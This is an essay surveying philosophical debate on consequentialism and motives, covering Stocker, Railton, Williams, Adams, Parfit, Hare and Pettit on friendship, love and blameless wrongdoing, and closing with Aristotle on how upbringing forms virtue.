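He asks us to imagine that we are in hospital, recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits yet again, having crossed town to cheer us up. We thank him so warmly that he protests that he always tries to do his duty, or what he thinks is best. At first this sounds like modesty, but as we talk we realise that he means it literally. He came because it was his duty, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up, and not because we are friends.

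If the last explanation is right, Smith is a good utilitarian. Stocker thinks Smith's visit still lacks something, including moral merit, because his motive has nothing essentially to do with the patient.

Stocker's general argument is that love and friendship require caring about a particular person as a final end. If someone looks after you only because you are a source of pleasure, anything that produced as much pleasure would do instead. He doesn't think it helps to count love itself as a good, as the philosopher G. E. Moore did. Suppose Ada wants to produce as much good as possible, and knows that love is a great good. Stocker considers what she might be aiming at when she spends time with her husband:

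- She might be aiming at the good in general. Then she has no special commitment to love, and would be just as willing to go skiing or write poetry if that produced as much good.
- She might be aiming at the particular good of love. Then any other man who allowed her to produce as much of it would do as well as her husband.
- She might be aiming at *this* love, with this man. Then she does seem to love him, but it is no longer clear that she is trying to maximise the good.

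An agent can have love or the motive of maximising the good, but not both at once. Stocker says she can still attain what her theory values, but not by trying to live directly by it.

This argument is persuasive about goods that partly consist in having a certain motive. Stocker accepts that many other worthwhile things don't depend on motives. Someone can feed the sick well for many different reasons, and our reasons for changing a flat tyre hardly affect whether we get back on the road. Ada's motive also matters little when she gives to the malaria charity, but it matters much more when she sits at a friend's bedside.

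Ada could try an indirect strategy of developing other motives because they would lead to better results. Stocker had considered this and admitted that an egoist might manage to forget his egoism and start caring about people. But he wondered how such a person would check whether the change was benefiting him, and whether he would need a mental alarm clock to wake him from his unselfishness now and then. Stocker thought such a life might be possible but was hardly ideal, since it is hard enough to hide part of one's personality from other people, let alone from oneself. He added that anyone who came to think love needs further justification could keep loving only through something like self-deception.

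### Williams on projects

Bernard Williams argued in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) that the project of producing the best outcomes is empty unless people have other projects for it to serve. If ten friends choosing a restaurant each want only whatever would best satisfy the group, none of them has a preference of their own, such as for Thai food, a vegetarian menu, or getting home by nine. No restaurant would then be a better or worse choice, because none would satisfy anyone more than another.

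Williams used "project" broadly enough to include ordinary wants, so a child with malaria who wants her fever to stop would count as having a project, even if she has never had a plan. This offers a reply to a utilitarian who might object that some outcomes, such as the child's suffering, are bad whatever people's projects are.

His argument shows that somebody must want something other than the best outcome, but not that Ada must. If nine of the friends like Thai food, the tenth can devote herself entirely to finding them a good Thai restaurant. Similarly, Ada can act only for the best outcome as long as other people want to be healthy.

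Williams also objected that pursuing the best outcome could harm the person who pursues it. As Railton reports the objection, many people have "ground projects", which give their lives shape and meaning, and a person may be damaged if she has to see these as always open to being overridden by moral considerations. Consequentialists also hold people responsible for whatever good they fail to do. If Ada spends her evenings playing the cello when she could be raising money, she is responsible for the extra good the money would have done. Williams thought that accepting so much responsibility would force most people to give up their deepest commitments, or at least be prepared to. Philosophers usually describe this as a threat to integrity, meaning the unity between a person and what she cares about.

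Railton replies that people often acquire their ground projects from their family or class when they are young, and that they lose some autonomy if they never question them. He also points out that protecting existing projects can be unfair to other people. Women's demands for equality disrupted the ground projects of many men, but made better lives possible for a great many women.

Railton thinks that how much morality disrupts our lives depends on how bad the world is and what institutions exist. If a country has no disaster relief, people everywhere may have to drop what they are doing after an earthquake. If it has a good publicly funded service, they would probably only get in the way. With better institutions, Ada would certainly have to put down her cello less often. But Williams also objected to her having to be *ready* to put it down, and she would still have to be ready in a better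 world. Railton admits that he hasn't fully answered Williams on this point.

### John, Anne, Juan and Linda

Railton's own account of what goes wrong begins with John, whom many people consider a model husband. John is sensitive to his wife Anne's needs and goes out of his way to meet them. When a friend praises him, John says that people should help those they are especially well placed to help, and that he knows Anne better than anyone else and is so fond of her that helping her is no great burden. He adds that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of the ones they love.

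All of this is kind and probably true. But Railton thinks Anne might be hurt to hear it, because she might have hoped that John looked after her partly for her own sake. John never gives "It's Anne" as his reason. He regards her, their marriage and even his own affection from a distance, as considerations that anyone could weigh. Railton calls this alienation, roughly an estrangement that involves some loss. John needn't be unhappy, or even know that anything is missing.

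Railton then describes Juan, who is also seen as a model husband. Asked about his care for his wife, Juan says: "I love Linda. I even like her." He says that after all they have been through, doing things for her is almost a part of him. His friend knows that Juan has principles, and asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a marriage like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who needed help most. He thinks people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out. But he adds that you can't always put your family first.

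John and Juan could both defend their marriages by pointing to the good those marriages do. John looks after his wife because of that good, whereas Juan looks after his wife, Linda, for her own sake and thinks about the wider good only when he asks whether he can justify living as he does.

To explain how a consequentialist could be like Juan, Railton distinguishes two views:

- *Subjective consequentialism* is the view that whenever we face a choice, we should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then try to do it.
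- *Objective consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however we come to choose it.

This is the distinction between a decision procedure and a criterion of rightness. Railton uses it to describe the *sophisticated consequentialist*, who has "a standing commitment to leading an objectively consequentialist life" but no special attachment to any way of making decisions. Such a person will often avoid calculating, because calculating often does harm. In an emergency there is no time for it. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a rise will talk himself out of it, and a tightrope walker had better not reflect on the value of concentrating. Deliberation can also lead to a regress, because a person could first ask how long to spend deliberating, and before that, how long to spend on *that* question. Railton answers that people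 have standing dispositions to give more or less time to different sorts of decision, so they don't have to start the regress.

Railton presents Juan as such a person. Juan usually acts out of love for Linda, not to bring about the best outcome, but "he would seek to lead a different sort of life" if he thought his present one morally indefensible. Philosophers call this the counterfactual condition because it concerns what Juan would do in circumstances that may never arise.

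This is a good reply to Stocker's charge of self-deception. Juan doesn't need to forget his principles in order to love Linda, any more than the tennis player needs to forget that he wants to win. He has no alarm clock either, only a willingness to listen when a friend asks him an awkward question. But Juan has at least two standing dispositions, his love for Linda and his commitment to living defensibly, so Railton hasn't described someone who is moved by the best outcome without one. Juan also wants Linda's happiness for its own sake, whereas Stocker was criticising someone who wanted only the best outcome.

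### Juan's extra trip

The counterfactual condition becomes less simple when Juan has to choose between Linda and somebody needier. In Railton's example, the couple work in different places and usually meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and harried, so Juan decides to make an extra trip to see her. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a village suffering from drought. Suppose that this would be better overall, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could send the money if he tried, but he goes to see Linda instead.

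Railton says that Juan did the wrong thing but may have the right character. To be the sort of man who would have stayed at home, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime.

Suppose Juan makes 20 such trips in his life, and each does 5 units less good than sending the fare would have done, for a total loss of 20 × 5 = 100 units. Suppose also that the less devoted character that would have kept him at home would have made the rest of his life worse by 150 units. Then he does better by 150 − 100 = 50 units if he is devoted, even though he acts wrongly 20 times. But if the less devoted character would have made the rest of his life worse by only 60 units, he would do better by 100 − 60 = 40 units if he were less devoted.

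Railton claims only that the facts *may* favour devotion, and he offers no evidence about how cynical husbands become. Ada might wonder why Juan can't be devoted in general and still send the money this time. Railton accepts that staying at home once might not change Juan's character at all. But he argues that people can't fine-tune their devotion to give way in exactly the cases where that would be best.

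The example shows that the condition can't apply to each act separately. If it did, Juan would have to give up every trip he knew wasn't for the best, and he would end up making decisions as John does. The condition has to apply to something larger, such as his marriage or his way of life. Railton adds that even a committed person can only try to meet it, since nobody has enough information to be sure of leading the best life open to him.

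It is also hard to tell whether someone meets the condition. A neighbour of Juan's might simply adore his wife and have learned to make the same speech about burnout and the good of close relationships. The two men will behave identically for as long as their marriages seem defensible. They would behave differently only if, say, both learned that their comfortable lives depended on defrauding pensioners, and only Juan was willing to change anything. Juan's commitment to the good, like a standing desire, may therefore be real and yet have no visible effect for decades.

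### Is a conditional friend a friend?

Anne was hurt by what John was thinking. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* (1995), Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argue that Linda has something to worry about too, even if Juan thinks only of her. Railton moved the commitment to the best outcome out of Juan's motives and into a disposition that governs his relationships. Cocking and Oakley think he misplaced the problem, which lies in the disposition itself, because relationships differ in their governing conditions as well as in their motives.

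Cocking and Oakley think that someone who would end a friendship as soon as he could do more good without it isn't a genuine friend, whatever he feels in the meantime. Similarly, a salesman may enjoy lunch with a client, ask after her children and mean it. But if he would stop calling her the day she changed jobs, she is right to think he isn't much of a friend, even though he never thought about a sale during lunch.

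Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, Woodcock (2010) reports that Neera Badhwar considers it logically inconsistent to value friends as ends and justify friendship by its results, and that William Wilcox thinks the combination is psychologically unworkable.

One reply is that all friendships are conditional. Railton points out that people can be committed to both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, even though they can't honor both commitments when the two conflict. Whether we care about someone for her own sake depends on where our reasons come from, not on how strong they are. Arrell (2014), in *The Source and Robustness of Duties of Friendship*, makes a related point about how much change a friendship should survive. We would doubt that someone was ever our friend if he left because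 we had lost our looks, but we could hardly expect him to stay if we became monstrously cruel to him.

Cocking and Oakley can accept all of this and still say that the salesman's condition is the wrong kind, and that Juan's is too. When cruelty ends a friendship, the reason is something one friend did to the other. If Juan left Linda because he could do more good elsewhere, such as in a village without a well, his reason might have nothing to do with how she had treated him. Railton himself allows that it probably matters what a commitment depends on, as well as how easily it would be given up.

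But ordinary friends sometimes put outsiders first. Woodcock's example is a friend in financial trouble who asks for help embezzling money from innocent investors. Most of us think we should refuse, even if refusing ends the friendship. So a decent friendship can depend partly on what happens to strangers. Being ready to leave whenever strangers would benefit slightly more still seems incompatible with friendship.

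Elinor Mason tries to remove that readiness. In *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998), she argues that a consequentialist can foresee that her friendships would suffer if she were disposed to end them whenever they failed to produce the best outcome. If real friendships are worth having, the consequentialist should have a disposition in favour of friendship. The counterfactual condition then applies to this general disposition, not to each friend. According to Woodcock, Mason thinks that a consequentialist would give up the disposition only in strange circumstances. Her example is Sam, who contracts a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar.

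This protects Linda very well, but it also protects bad friends. Card (2004) describes a friend who tries to draw him into a life of crime and drugs. On Mason's account, he could leave this friend only by concluding that he should give up friends altogether. Some of Mason's defenders answer that such a relationship lacks the love and respect that make friendship valuable, so the disposition doesn't cover it. Woodcock doubts this, because the friends who keep us sane can also give us reasons to do wrong.

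Woodcock proposes that a consequentialist should question her friendships often enough to avoid indefensible acts, but not so often that she can't commit herself to anyone. How often depends on the closeness of the relationship, how urgently strangers need help, and how much company she needs to keep going. He admits that this advice may sound trite, but he thinks it is hard to follow, because people must be able to stop thinking about the overall good most of the time without losing the ability to think about it.

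This seems the most plausible reading of Railton's condition. It doesn't specify exactly when Juan would leave Linda, but few husbands could specify exactly when they would leave their wives. Other defenders of consequentialism are more confident. Card thinks that the critics either misunderstand consequentialism or make too much of friendship, and *Friendship and consequentialism* (Conee, 2001) claims that consequentialism encourages reasonable people to be "tremendously good friends".

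However, the reply limits the best outcome's influence over Juan's daily life. That influence is greatest if he tests every act by the best outcome, but then he is no friend. He is a better friend if he tests only his marriage, or only his general disposition to have friends. In that case, most of what he does from day to day comes from love, and the best outcome influences him only on the rare occasions when he reconsiders how he lives.

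### Helen's reasons

Consequentialists can also point out that other moral theories separate motives from justifications. Railton pairs John with Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it, that they had agreed to stick together, and that she expects Lisa would do the same for her. Helen appeals to desert and reciprocity rather than good results, but Lisa may still find her answer chilling. Stocker agreed that the problem was general. He aimed his argument at duty-based theories as well as utilitarianism, and his hospital visitor could be following either.

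Woodcock lists several philosophers who have found the same split in other ethical theories. Simon Keller, for example, argues that it arises in virtue ethics. If an act is right because a virtuous person would do it, someone might visit a friend in hospital *because that is what a generous person would do*. The friend would be no happier with this explanation than with Smith's.

This reply shows that the split comes from using whatever justifies an act, described in general terms, as the motive, and not from defining the objective by outcomes. But it doesn't show that all these theories are equally hard to live with. Helen's principles will seldom require her to desert Lisa. A well-off consequentialist faces the conflict far more often, because she can nearly always find a stranger who needs her time more than her friends do.

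### Being moved and doing well

Unlike Hutcheson's man with no desire for heaps, Smith acts, crossing town to make his visit. If he came because he thought it would do the most good, then concern for the best outcome moved him, and Stocker's complaint is about what the visit was worth. The hedonist acts too, and his trouble comes from pursuing happiness doggedly. These arguments are therefore about how effective a single-minded concern for the outcome is, and they assume that someone could have that concern and act on it.

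How well acting only for the best outcome works depends partly on what people are like. Woodcock discusses the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who, by colleagues' accounts, lived rather like a monk, with very few close relationships. In 1977 Nader publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, a former member of his group who had joined the government, because she supported giving car makers more time to install air bags. She thought the bill would otherwise be vetoed. Nader later explained that he was working for people on the highway, and that saving their lives came before friendship and sentiment. When Woodcock wrote, Nader had been campaigning for more than 50 years with no sign of burning out.

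So at least one person seems able to do without the close friendships that Juan thinks people need. We can't tell from one case how common this is, or whether Nader would have saved more lives if he had kept more friends. Woodcock suspects that most people would find such a life unbearable, and he notes that Nader grew up in a stable and caring family. Nader may have needed close relationships to develop his concern for strangers, even if he could later sustain it with few of them.

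In Railton's most extreme case, an all-knowing demon punishes humanity terribly unless people follow the morality of Immanuel Kant, who did not judge acts by their results. Consequentialists would then have a reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory, because acting on consequentialist motives would lead to a worse outcome. Some philosophers would say that this refutes consequentialism, because people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly without violating it. Railton answers that teaching and adopting a theory are acts, and that a consequentialist has no reason to exempt them from being judged by their consequences. He concludes that consequentialism could still be true even if believing it were disastrous.

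If Ada lived in that world and could take a pill that turned her into a Kantian, her desire for the best outcome would give her a motive to take it. Taking the pill would be the last thing she did only for the sake of the best outcome.

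## Which motives does an outcome standard tell people to have?

A pill that changed what Ada wanted would have consequences, just as her gift to the malaria charity would. Consequentialists can therefore judge any motive, as they judge any act, by how good the world would be if somebody had it. They needn't conclude that people should want only the best outcome. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian whose ultimate standard was universal happiness, reasoned that if people produce more happiness by acting from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

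In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) turned this thought into a theory on which one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that having it does more good. By this standard, a morally perfect person would have the most useful desires humans can have, each at its most useful strength. Some of these desires would be standing dispositions, such as love for a child, and others might last only an afternoon.

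Motives have effects that don't depend on what anyone intentionally does, and we would miss these effects if we judged motives only by whether they lead to the best acts. Tucker, in *Consequentialism and Our Best Selves*, gives the example of a patient who discovers that her doctor cares only about gaining medical knowledge. The discovery may upset her even if the treatment is the same. A spy's fear may likewise give him away through movements he never meant to make.

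### Jack at Chartres

Adams's main example is Jack, an art lover visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack had planned to spend only the morning there, but he is so excited that he stays all day, trying to see everything. Late in the visit he is studying the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest and won't remember well. Because he has stayed so long, he will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped the carvings, but he dismisses the thought because he cares more about seeing the whole cathedral than about maximising happiness.

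If we judge each act by its consequences, Jack is wrong to stay. But if he had cared more about maximising happiness, he would probably have enjoyed the whole visit less. *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?* (Skidmore 2017) reports illustrative numbers that Fred Feldman made up for the case. The last row combines Feldman's figures to show what would happen if Jack loved the cathedral and left early anyway.

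| What Jack wants and does | Morning | Afternoon | Total happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to see everything, and stays | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Wants to maximise happiness, and leaves early | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Wants to see everything, but leaves early | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Jack's love of the cathedral adds 5 units to the morning and costs 4 in the afternoon, so it is better than wanting maximum happiness by 1 unit. But once he has it, he would do better by 12 − 8 = 4 units if he left early, so the best motive leads him to do the wrong thing. If the love had added only 3 units to the morning, the total would have been 8 − 2 = 6, and Jack would have done better to want maximum happiness. Adams claims only that the case is plausible, which it probably is, since checking the time can make sightseeing less enjoyable.

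One could object that Jack should have loved the cathedral just as much and wanted to maximise happiness even more, to get all 12 units. Adams thinks a person that concerned to "squeeze out the last drop of utility" wouldn't have enjoyed the morning as much. He also doubts that wanting many particular things, each in proportion to its usefulness, would have helped. Jack would then have wanted an early start on the road much more than he did, which would also have spoiled the morning.

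Jack also can't defend staying by pointing to the good that his love does. Looking at the choir screen didn't cause the pleasures of the morning, and he would have kept them if he had left. Adams considers a cleverer defence, in which Jack used to be an excessively conscientious utilitarian and took a course in capriciousness to cure himself. His lingering might then seem part of a good decision he made years ago, as hitting the ground is part of jumping from a burning building. But Jack can still walk out if he wants to, unlike someone who has jumped and can't avoid hitting the ground.

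### Martha, Mary and the greedy industrialist

Adams distinguishes the motives people should *have* from those they should *try* to have. He describes Martha, whose desire to maximise happiness dominates everything she does. She realises that she and her acquaintances would be happier if she had strong interests of her own, but she has tried many times to develop some and always failed. Mary has always had such interests without working at them, and largely because of them, her motives have done more good than Martha's. Although Martha has acted as well as she possibly could, a motive utilitarian still has a reason to say that Mary has lived better.

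The outcome-defined objective already motivates Martha. By that objective's test, she would be better off with other motives, but she can't get them by wanting them.

The test can also favour nasty motives. An industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than kindness would, but most of us would still call it the worse motive. A utilitarian could reply that we should judge a kind of motive by its average effects, not by its effects on one occasion. Adams shows how hard it is to say what kind a motive belongs to. A woman might want to protect Henry Franklin, who is her husband, the head of her government, and a man she knows has betrayed the public trust. Her wish could be classed under any of these descriptions, and the resulting kinds of wish surely have very different average effects.

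Tucker discusses an extreme version of the problem from Richard Chappell, in which a demon will destroy the world unless you want other people to suffer. A consequentialist has to say that you should want this, but something still seems wrong with the desire. Chappell concludes that we need to ask whether a motive is fitting as well as whether it is fortunate. Tucker thinks we can do without the extra concept, because a person who wants others to suffer mistakenly sees their suffering as good. Chappell's distinction seems closer to what people mean when they call a motive good, though it doesn't change which desire you should have in this case.

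### Clare's blameless wrongdoing

Derek Parfit gave an example with higher stakes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Clare can either give her child some benefit or give an unfortunate stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him or her. A consequentialist will say that she acted wrongly. But most of the best sets of motives people could have include strong love for their children, and Clare acted from one of those sets. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. If Clare felt guilty, or other people resented what she did, that could only weaken a love she ought to have.

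Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. He accepted that consequentialism might be self-defeating in this way, since people who all became pure do-gooders would lose their close attachments. He didn't think this refuted consequentialism, because a consequentialist who knew it would have no reason to want everyone to be a pure do-gooder. It would be more damaging if people made things worse by *successfully* doing what consequentialism required. Clare's case doesn't show this, since she didn't do what consequentialism required.

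In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare proposed a way to combine useful motives with an outcome standard. He thought people usually do best to think at what he called the intuitive level, where they follow fairly simple principles, backed by feelings that make them reluctant to lie and sorry when they do. At the critical level, they ask which principles and feelings would have the best results, and what to do when principles conflict. In one of Hare's examples, a man has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford, but a lifelong friend turns up from Australia and wants to be shown the colleges that afternoon. The man can't do both, so he has to think critically.

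Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything, has no biases, and could therefore think critically all the time. Humans have too little information and are too good at finding excuses, so we need principles that we won't abandon whenever a clever argument occurs to us.

Bernard Williams objected that people can't keep the two levels separate. He doubted that Clare could decide, while thinking critically, that her love is a device for producing good results, and then go back to loving her child as though the child simply mattered. This seems too pessimistic. A mother can wonder on Sunday whether she is too devoted to her son, and comfort him on Monday without wondering about it. But she needs a settled disposition to stop wondering, and only Hare's archangel could manage without one.

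### Could Jack have left early?

Some philosophers think the case of Clare reveals a contradiction in judging acts and motives separately. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Clare ought to help the stranger, because that act would have the best outcome.
2. Clare ought to love her child strongly, because that motive would have the best outcome.
3. So she ought to love her child strongly *and* help the stranger.
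4. She can't do both, because if she loves her child that strongly, she will help the child.
5. But nobody ought to do what they can't do.

Feldman would solve this by denying that Clare ought to help the stranger. He thinks people ought to bring about whatever happens in the best of the possible worlds still open to them, and he applies this to Jack on the morning of his visit. If Jack's love of the cathedral will make it impossible for him to leave early, the most happiness he can have is 8 units, not 12. Staying at the choir screen is part of getting those 8, so he does nothing wrong. If he could instead love the cathedral all morning and switch to maximising happiness at two o'clock, he ought to do that. The best motive doesn't lead to a wrong act in either case.

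Jonathan Dancy treats Clare similarly. He argues that if Clare had helped the stranger, she would have had to be a different sort of person, with worse motives, and things would have gone worse overall. That conclusion depends heavily on how different she would have had to be. If she needed only to love her child slightly less for an hour, the stranger's gain could easily outweigh the loss. Parfit, like Railton, denied that people can adjust their love so precisely. He may be right, but whether parents can do this is a factual question, which we can't settle by deciding what to call an option.

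Skidmore thinks these solutions confuse being unwilling with being unable. He won't go to the cinema in the next few days, because he doesn't want to see any of the films, but he could go. In the same sense, Jack could leave and Clare could help the stranger. If people ought to do only what they *might* actually do, given their motives, then a stingy man has no duty to give more than his stinginess allows.

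Skidmore adapts an example of Elinor Mason's to show how bad this would be. Angela is lazy and malevolent, but trying to improve would only do harm, so her motives may be the best available to her. One morning she drives past a park and sees a toddler face down in a wading pool. Given her motives, there is no chance she will stop. If that means she can't stop, she has done nothing wrong by driving on.

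This is a convincing objection to Feldman's solution, and it also removes the contradiction, since Clare *can* love her child and help the stranger, although she won't. But Adams's original problem remains. Skidmore adds that Clare's love doesn't even have to determine what she does. If it strongly inclines her against helping the stranger, the best motive still conflicts with the best act.

Tucker accepts that Clare may be unable to do both but offers another way to avoid the contradiction. He treats what Clare ought to *do* and how she ought to *be* as separate questions, and he thinks no further "ought" covers both together. She can therefore fail in one way and succeed in the other.

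Tucker is more interested in which motives count as options. Adams compared motives that human beings in general could have, but Tucker says that a motive is an option for someone only if it is in her psychological control. We can sometimes change what moves us by deciding to imagine or reflect on something. In his example, Sally doesn't want to share her Halloween candy with Charlie Brown. If imagining how he feels would make her want to share, wanting to share is an option for her. If she comes to care a little about other people, she may understand them better and become able to care more.

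On this view, few people have to replace their loves with a desire to maximise the good, because few could do it, and those who tried would often make things worse. Martha presumably has the motives she ought to have, since her attempts to get better ones failed. Tucker similarly accepts that Lucy, who is cruel and can't be otherwise, is as she ought to be, though it would be better if she were different, and we should blame whatever made her cruel. This sounds odd, but we may have to accept it if we don't require people to have motives they can't get. Adams's theory avoids this because it ranks Lucy's motives below a kind person's whether or not she could change.

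### Wrongs that don't matter

Adams thought that a person who held both act and motive utilitarianism would struggle to take the standard for acts seriously, though he didn't say that the two contradict each other. She would approve of Jack knowingly doing wrong and not caring. Adams put her view as "There is a time to be moral, and a time to be amoral." But people usually expect someone with a moral obligation to care about meeting it.

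Skidmore answers with another story about Jack, who hears a guide say that the cathedral burned in 1194. He half remembers reading 1195 and thinks of writing the date down, but can't be bothered. Two years later he tells a friend that the fire was in 1195. He has a false belief because he made no effort to avoid it, but nobody would accuse him of not caring about the truth. Similarly, Skidmore says, a good utilitarian can care about doing right without caring about every lost unit of happiness.

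This works well for the choir screen, but less well for Clare if the stranger goes blind because she paid for her child to go to a better school. Parfit would still call her blameless. Adams thought there might be grave cases in which a person ought to feel guilty for neglecting an important duty, even though she could have fulfilled that duty only by having a motive to be ashamed of. His description fits what many parents would feel.

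Adams preferred to change the standard for acts. Under his conscience utilitarianism, we have a duty to do something only if the most useful kind of conscience would demand it. Such a conscience wouldn't trouble Jack about the choir screen, so he does nothing wrong. It would forbid petty shoplifting, even when the theft does very little harm. The drawback, as Skidmore points out, is that an act with bad or even disastrous results would not be wrong if it came from the best conscience. The objective would also no longer apply to acts directly, because we would use outcomes to rank consciences, then judge acts by the best one.

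### When the motive is part of the outcome

Jack's love of the cathedral *causes* happiness, and a drug might conceivably have caused as much. Pettit (2024) argues in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* that some dispositions have a closer connection with good outcomes, because certain goods exist only when people act from the right disposition. He calls these goods disposition-dependent consequences.

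Suppose you have just started a job and a colleague helps you move into your flat. The boxes get upstairs whether he is a friend or an opportunist who wants your favour. But the opportunist would have found an excuse if you had been less useful to him, while the friend would have come even if he had been in a bad mood or you had been poor company. Pettit thinks the friend has therefore given you something extra. If *b* is the value of getting the boxes upstairs and *f* is the value of the friendship he shows you, the opportunist's help is worth *b* and the friend's is worth *b* + *f*.

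Pettit compares respect to an air conditioner that keeps a room at 20 degrees. The room may be at 20 degrees today without it, but only the air conditioner ensures that the room would have stayed there if the weather had changed. Similarly, you don't have someone's respect just because he happens to leave you alone. He has to be disposed to let you make your own decisions in many other circumstances, including ones where he would dislike your choice.

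In Stocker's example, Smith visits a hospital patient out of duty or to do the most good. A consequentialist who counts goods such as friendship in the outcome can reply that the patient gets company but not friendship, so the outcome is worse than if a friend had come. Pettit agrees with Stocker that nobody can give friendship by calculating how to promote it.

Pettit argues that the patient benefits from his visitor being a friend, not only from *believing* that he is, because if you discover years later that someone was secretly hostile to you, you learn of something bad that had already happened to you. A separate worry is that people can't choose their motives, so Smith can choose to visit but not to visit *out of friendship*. Pettit replies that Smith can choose to attend to what a friend would notice, and can become a better friend over time. The second suggestion is more persuasive,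 because Smith could attend carefully to everything the patient needs this afternoon and still not be his friend.

An objective is outcome-defined in the strict sense if it makes no mention of anyone's motive for bringing the outcomes about. Suppose Ada pays for a youth club because she wants more friendship in her town. The outcome she wants includes other people's dispositions, but her objective is still outcome-defined, because the club will produce just as much friendship if she pays for it to get her name on the door. When she visits a sick friend, however, the value of the visit depends partly on why she came, so a full description of the outcome has to mention her motive. An objective that includes goods of this kind isn't outcome-defined in the strict sense. It is still consequentialist, because Pettit counts friendship and respect as equally good whoever gives them.

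Critics may suspect this makes consequentialism too easy to defend. Someone who thought lying was always wrong could say that honesty was a disposition-dependent good that outweighed all others, and call himself a consequentialist. Pettit therefore needs an independent reason to think these goods matter. His reason is that people want to be able to rely on one another. This is plausible for friendship and respect, but it wouldn't support giving honesty unlimited weight.

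A reviewer of Pettit's earlier book *The Robust Demands of the Good* agrees that friendship is among the most important goods and that actual favours aren't enough for it. But the reviewer compares Pettit's extra requirements about what people would have done to "Ptolemaic epicycles", the circles ancient astronomers added to make their theory fit the planets' movements. The objection has some force, since a bodyguard on a generous contract might protect his client whatever his mood or the circumstances without being her friend. Reliable help may therefore be a sign of friendship rather than what friendship consists in.

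*Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that Pettit's theory fails because it implies very implausible judgements about value. For instance, if help is worth more when it would have survived a bad mood, a little reliable help may be better than a lot of unreliable help, even on a day when no one was in a bad mood.

Even if Pettit is right about value, he hasn't explained how anyone comes to have the dispositions. Smith could accept that his visits would do more good if he were a friend, and feel no friendlier.

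### An objective on standby

If the best motives are things like love, respect and an interest in choir screens, people can still use the objective to judge motives, including their own. *Beyond Action* extends the consequentialist standard to ways of making decisions as well as motives. Adams thinks that "Have I lived well?" is an ethical question in its own right, not just a way of finding out what to do next. An old man with no important choices left could ask it.

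Pettit keeps a practical role for the objective too. He thinks people should usually let friendship or respect guide them, but remain ready to think about the overall good if they notice a red flag. Ada should help a friend move flat without calculating. If he asks her to help him move a body, she should reconsider. Williams had complained that people who keep looking out for exceptions have "one thought too many" to be real friends. Pettit answers that Ada can respond to a red flag without looking out for one, just as people leave a building when they smell smoke, even if they hadn't been checking for fires.

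This is a good answer to Williams, but Ada can notice the flag only if she is already sensitive to goods other than friendship. That requires a standing disposition, much as Railton's sophisticated consequentialist needs a lasting commitment to the good. The objective can influence her while it is inactive only because she has that disposition.

If the objective never motivated anyone, even as a backup motive, it could still be the correct test, but nobody would have Mary's interests *because* they were better than Martha's. The person who cares about the test doesn't have to be the one whose motives are being judged. For example, a parent or teacher who wants the best outcome might encourage a child to love music or tell the truth for its own sake.

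The parent then has to ask how useful it is to encourage a motive. Adams notes that this is different from asking how useful it is to have the motive, which was his question about Jack. Jack's love of Chartres may have been the best motive he could have had that day, but a father who praised his children for staying in cathedrals until nightfall might make them hate cathedrals.

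## How does upbringing turn a moral standard into a motive?

Aristotle doubted that parents could give their children good motives just by explaining why those motives are good. At the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he remarks that if arguments were enough to make people good, those who supply them would have earned enormous fees. He thought arguments could encourage young people who already loved what is noble, but that most people live by their feelings and avoid wrongdoing only because they fear punishment. He compared a student's soul to soil that someone has to prepare before the seed will grow.

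The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether brief exposure to moral argument changes behavior in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 university students to read and discuss an article about either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. This doesn't refute Aristotle, because the change was small and the students who changed may already have cared about animals. Students could also watch a video on their topic, which may have affected them more than the arguments did.

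### Learning by doing

Aristotle thought that people aren't born with virtues but can acquire them through practice, much as they acquire crafts. A stone, by contrast, can't be trained to rise, however often someone throws it into the air. People become builders by building, and they become just by acting justly. They can also become bad builders by building badly, so a learner needs someone to correct him.

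It seems that only a just person can do just things, and if so, nobody could become just by doing them. Aristotle answered that a beginner can do a just thing without being just, as he can write a word correctly by luck or because somebody tells him the letters. To act as a just person does, he must know what he is doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and settled character. A boy who gives back a borrowed toy because his mother is watching isn't yet just, but he has done a just thing, and by doing so often enough he may come to want to. Hume's circle about the loan isn't a problem for this account, because the first few repayments don't need an honest motive.

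Practice is supposed to change what a child enjoys as well as what he does. Aristotle treated pleasure and pain as signs of character. Someone who turns down a third helping but resents doing so still has something to learn, because a temperate person would be content to refuse it.

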